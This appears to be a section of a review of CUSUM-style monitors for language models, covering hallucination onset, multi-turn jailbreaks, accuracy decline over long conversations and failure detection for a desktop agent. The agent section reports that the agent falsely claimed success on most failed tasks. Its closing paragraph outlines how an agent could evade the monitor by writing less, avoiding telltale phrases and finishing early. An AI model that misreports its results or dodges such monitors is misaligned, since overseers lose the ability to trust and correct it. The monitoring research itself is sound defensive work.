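### The onset of a hallucination

Itkin monitors the response instead of the prompt, to detect when a model starts to hallucinate, that is, to state things that are false or unsupported. The test data are 2,700 responses in which people marked any hallucinated passages, and 943 of the responses had at least one.

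Each token has 33 features, including the probabilities the model gave it and a measure of whether other text supports the claim. A small recurrent neural network, which carries information from one token to the next, uses these features to estimate the probability p that the token is hallucinated. The CUSUM increment is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), minus k, where k is halfway between the average log-odds for faithful tokens and for hallucinated ones. The total therefore drifts down in a faithful response.

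To set the thresholds, Itkin joined all the faultless responses end to end, counted the alarms, and adjusted each detector until they all had the same ARL0. These are the results at an ARL0 of 100 tokens.

| Detector | Delay when it catches the onset | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, each token alone | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, each token alone | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
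| Recurrent network, no CUSUM | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The fastest detector also caught the fewest onsets. A detector can look fast by catching only the obvious cases, so Itkin also calculated the delay with misses included, setting the delay for each miss to the number of tokens left in the response. This gave a delay of 56 to 66 tokens.

An alarm before the onset also counts as a miss, so some of the "missed" responses had an alarm that came too early. This probably explains why the recurrent CUSUM caught more onsets with a stricter threshold, 32% at an ARL0 of 200 compared with 19% at 50. At these settings, false alarms are so common that many would interrupt a response before it went wrong. Limiting them to about 1% of responses would require an ARL0 of 12,000, far outside the range in the experiment.

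#### A better score or more accumulation

Most of the reduction in detection delay came from replacing the linear classifier with a nonlinear one, which cut the delay by 12.9 tokens. Running a CUSUM on the nonlinear classifier's scores cut it by another 4.5, to 13.4 tokens. Switching to the recurrent network saved a further 1.9, which could be due to chance. When Itkin retrained the detectors five times, accumulating scores saved 3.4 tokens on average. A team could therefore get most of the benefit by running a CUSUM on an ordinary nonlinear classifier's scores.

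Accumulation helped much more with adversarial suffixes than with hallucinations. One likely reason is that some of the 33 features already summarise the preceding tokens, so part of the accumulation happens before the CUSUM begins. Hallucinated passages are also short, at about 11 tokens on average, so with a delay of 11.5 tokens the alarm may often come after the passage has ended. The alarm can still be a reason to withdraw the response, but someone reading along will already have seen the false claim.

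The first-order formula gives a delay of only about 1.3 tokens for a detector that uses all the information in the features. Itkin estimates that the features carry 3.5 nats of information per token about the change and that the learned score uses 0.78 nats of it, which raises the formula's delay to 5.9 tokens. The remaining gap between the formula's delay and the observed delay arises because the formula assumes successive scores are independent, but their correlation is 0.94.

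Rescaling the scores can't close this gap. Itkin tried adding a new signal by having a model write each response five more times and measuring how much the new versions contradicted the original, but any change in the delay was within chance. Much of the information in the features lies in how widely they vary, while a CUSUM on the score mainly detects shifts in the average. A CUSUM designed to detect the change in variation caught 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the best per-token classifier.

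### Jailbreaks spread over several turns

In a multi-turn jailbreak, a user leads a model towards harmful content through a series of messages that each look harmless. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is designed to raise the alarm before the model complies. Once per turn, just before the model (Qwen2.5-7B) replies, a small network uses the model's internal state to estimate the risk that the reply will be harmful. The CUSUM adds up the log-odds of that risk after subtracting their average in benign conversations.

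The system can also raise an alarm before the total reaches the threshold. When the total is high, a *world model*, which predicts how the model's safety state will change, simulates the next three turns. It does this eight times with messages from known attacks and eight times with benign ones. If the attack messages push the simulated total much higher than the benign messages do, the system raises the alarm.

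Yan and colleagues define compliance as the first reply that at least two of three safety classifiers judge harmful. On three sets of conversations, the alarm came an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before that reply. Between 6.6% and 8.0% of benign conversations raised a false alarm.

The alarm's lead over compliance depends heavily on how compliance is defined. On the main set, the alarm comes an average of 1.11 turns before compliance when two classifiers must agree and 1.54 turns before when all three must. If one classifier is enough, it comes an average of 1.53 turns after compliance. The system did better under all three definitions than the four competitors tested this way, so its ranking against them is more reliable than the claim that it warns early. Yan and colleagues also don't state what lead they assign to the 11% of attacks that the system missed.

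#### What the CUSUM contributed

They removed one part of the system at a time and repeated the test on the main set.

| Version | Lead, in turns | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.11 | 88.7% | 7.9% |
| Without CUSUM | 1.49 | 93.8% | 13.8% |
| Without simulated futures | 0.53 | 75.4% | 10.2% |
| Simulated attacks only | 1.01 | 86.2% | 25.6% |

The CUSUM delayed the alarms and caught fewer attacks, but it cut false alarms by more than two-fifths. The early warning comes mainly from the simulated futures. A higher threshold would also have reduced false alarms in the version without the CUSUM. To measure what accumulation adds, Yan and colleagues would have had to compare the versions at the same false-alarm rate, as Itkin did.

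The false-alarm rate also rose from 7.9% to 10.2% in the row without simulated futures. Simulation can only add alarms to those from the CUSUM, so removing it should have lowered the rate or left it unchanged. The risk scores or the threshold must have changed as well, perhaps because the simulated futures also help to train the network that estimates the risk. Some of the loss in lead may then come from poorer scores.

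#### Why the optimality theorem doesn't apply

The proof that CUSUM is optimal requires increments that are log-likelihood ratios. Yan and colleagues describe CUSUM as provably optimal, but they subtract the benign average from each turn's log-odds, and the results are not log-likelihood ratios. If a classifier were perfectly calibrated and had learned from equal numbers of harmful and harmless turns, its log-odds would already be the log-likelihood ratio, so nothing should be subtracted. For example, a risk of 0.2 has log-odds of −1.4 and should lower the total by 1.4. If the benign average is −3, subtracting it raises the total by 1.6 instead, so a turn that is 80% likely to be harmless counts as evidence of an attack.

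Subtracting the benign average also sets k = 0. Yan and colleagues gave their benign conversations about as many turns as the attacks, so length can't explain their results. But these conversations average only about five turns on the main set. At baseline, a total with k = 0 grows roughly with the square root of the length, so it would be about three times as high after 50 harmless turns as after five. Long conversations could therefore have a false-alarm rate well above 7.9%.

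The theorem also assumes independent measurements, but each risk score here is based on the whole conversation so far. A suspicious message at turn 2 can also raise the scores at turns 3 and 4, so the CUSUM counts it three times. The monitor can still be useful, but its false-alarm rate has to come from tests on realistic conversations because no theorem gives it.

The test conversations were easier than real ones in one respect. GPT-4o wrote the benign conversations, and Yan and colleagues regenerated any that a safety classifier flagged. So the test contains few if any of the harmless questions that look dangerous but that real users sometimes ask, such as which household chemicals they shouldn't mix.

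### Conversations that decline from the start

A conversation can also go wrong without an attack. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested models on 100-turn dialogues that required them to track changing quantities, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Each turn reported new events and asked a question with an exact answer. In one version, the model saw the full conversation, including its own earlier replies. In the other, it saw only the latest message and a correct summary of the current state.

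| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Turns 6–20 | Turns 21–100 | With summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

With the full history, accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns, even in dialogues whose questions never got harder. A CUSUM that takes its baseline from the start of the conversation can't detect this, because the decline begins before the baseline is set. Calibrating on other conversations didn't help, because accuracy collapsed in those too. In most configurations, Şenol found no threshold on accuracy that kept false alarms to 5%.

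The correct summary removes the collapse, so Şenol used those dialogues to test detectors on a simpler problem, in which the questions became harder at planned points. Across 18 dialogues per model, a CUSUM with rules fixed in advance detected 6 of 18 changes in Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 in Gemma 3 12B within 33 turns.

Much of this failure came from the design of the monitor. It averaged accuracy over 20 turns and ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, but the first change came at turn 34 in many dialogues. Şenol later tried a CUSUM on the unaveraged results, with the first 30 turns as the baseline. It caught 13 to 15 of the 18 changes in each model. However, with a threshold set on GPT-4o-mini, it also raised false alarms in 3 of 12 unchanged Llama dialogues. These detectors also need the correct answers, which nobody has during a real conversation.

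#### Signals that stayed calm

The signals that a live monitor could compute were worse indicators of failure. With the full history, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% at the start to 8% near the end. Over the same turns, the similarity between repeated answers to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and a measure of whether the reasoning contradicts itself changed only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model with the wrong stock level in its history can reason from it consistently and give the same wrong answer every time. A CUSUM set to detect falling consistency would then miss the failure.

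#### How little one conversation can show

Even with the right signal, 100 turns may not be enough. Şenol derives the smallest fall in accuracy that a one-time check of an average over W turns can detect. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, it is about

(1.64σ₀ + 0.84σ₁) / √(mW)

Here m is the number of conversations in the average, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer before and after the fall. If accuracy starts at 80% and W is 20, the smallest fall detectable from one conversation is 24 percentage points. Averaging six conversations lowers this limit to 10 points, and averaging 18 lowers it to 5.

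A monitor that checks after every turn needs stricter limits to avoid false alarms, which makes it less likely to detect a real change. In simulations with the actual detectors, monitoring a single conversation gave an 80% chance of detection only when accuracy fell by about 50 points, but the planned changes lowered it by only 10 to 30. Combining six conversations at each turn reduced the fall needed for the same chance of detection to 20 points, and combining 18 reduced it to 10.

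On the real dialogues, a CUSUM on groups of six detected all three kinds of planned change in both Llama and Gemma. However, each model had only two unchanged groups to test for false alarms, and one of the four groups raised an alarm. Even for the model with no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 78%. Pooling is promising, but it returns to monitoring a whole service. It can show that long conversations are getting worse, but not which user has a wrong answer.

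The models were fairly small or old, and the tasks were all arithmetic or state tracking. Stronger models may keep track for longer, and Şenol had to exclude one because even the hardest questions were too easy for it. A team can avoid part of the problem by storing the current state in a database and sending it with each request.

### Setting a false-alarm rate for the whole run

An agent that operates a computer produces a somewhat longer stream, with up to 100 steps per task. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) monitored one on 361 desktop tasks. The agent failed 71 and reported success in 64 of those failures, so its own reports were a poor signal of failure.

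At each step, the monitor adds up six standardised signals, including the number of tokens the agent writes, how unexpected the next screen is, and how often the agent uses phrases such as "not working". It then runs a CUSUM with k = 0.5 on the sum. If the six signals are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of about 2.4, so k would be only about 0.2 in the usual units of standard deviations.

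Kumar and colleagues avoid both ARL0 and F1 in choosing the threshold. They use a procedure called Learn-then-Test, which needs only successful runs:

1. Measure the signals' normal values on one part of the successful runs.
2. Run the CUSUM on the rest, starting with a very high threshold.
3. Test whether the results rule out a false-alarm rate above the limit, say 10%.
4. Lower the threshold step by step while they do, and keep the last one that passes.

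With 95% confidence, the resulting threshold raises an alarm on at most 10% of successful runs like these. Each run counts once, regardless of how many steps it has or how closely they depend on one another. The guarantee therefore requires no model of the signals and holds even if k is badly chosen, although the monitor may then catch fewer failures.

Even if none of the successful runs raises an alarm, the procedure needs at least 29 of them to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. A chatbot provider could apply the same procedure to benign prompts or conversations, which are easier to collect than successful agent runs.

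#### Comparing it with a step counter

Failed runs were 2.4 times as long as successful ones, so an alarm that only counts steps might work nearly as well. Kumar and colleagues tested this by giving the same kind of guarantee to an alarm that goes off after a fixed number of steps and to a CUSUM on token count alone. The table shows the share of failures each caught.

| Limit on false alarms | Six-signal CUSUM | Token CUSUM | Step count |
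|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 27% | 18% |
| 10% | 41% | 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 56% | 38% | 47% |

Length accounts for most of what the monitor detects, but the other signals add some detections at the two looser limits. The comparison slightly favours the simpler alarms, because only the six-signal CUSUM was tested on runs that were not used to set its threshold. With only 71 failures, a gap of seven percentage points is five runs.

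At the 10% limit, the alarm typically came 31 steps before the end of a failed run, which left time to act. Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the failed tasks with a stronger model ready to correct the agent after an alarm. The stronger model stepped in on 38 tasks, and the agent completed 23. When they reran all 70 with the stronger model as planner from the start, 23 were also completed. They didn't compare this with having the stronger model step in at random moments, so it's unclear how much the timing of the alarms mattered.

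#### An alarm that isn't a CUSUM

A short run also suits a simpler method than e-detectors, which open a new bet at every measurement. Kumar and colleagues tested an alarm that bets one dollar at the first step and keeps reinvesting the money. If the run is normal and the bet is fair, the chance that the money *ever* reaches ten dollars is at most 10%. In an endless stream, such a lifetime limit makes late changes slow to detect, but this matters less here because the run soon ends. The alarm went off falsely on 9.7% of successful runs. It warned earlier than the CUSUM but caught fewer failures.

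#### Failures that leave no trace

Neither alarm can detect a failure that looks like a success. At the 10% limit, the CUSUM caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications, where the agent tended to struggle for a long time. It caught 22% on browser tasks and none on document or media-player tasks. Those failures were usually quick and ended with the agent confidently claiming success. In one document task, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan was wrong.

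The threshold also stops being valid when the agent changes. When Kumar and colleagues applied it to runs with a stronger planner, the false-alarm rate tripled. A team would have to recalibrate the threshold on new successful runs after each such update.

They tested only an agent that had no reason to hide its failures. An agent with a reason to hide them could write less, avoid the telltale phrases and finish early. They advise against ever training an agent on the monitor's alarms, because it could learn to avoid triggering the alarm without avoiding the failure.
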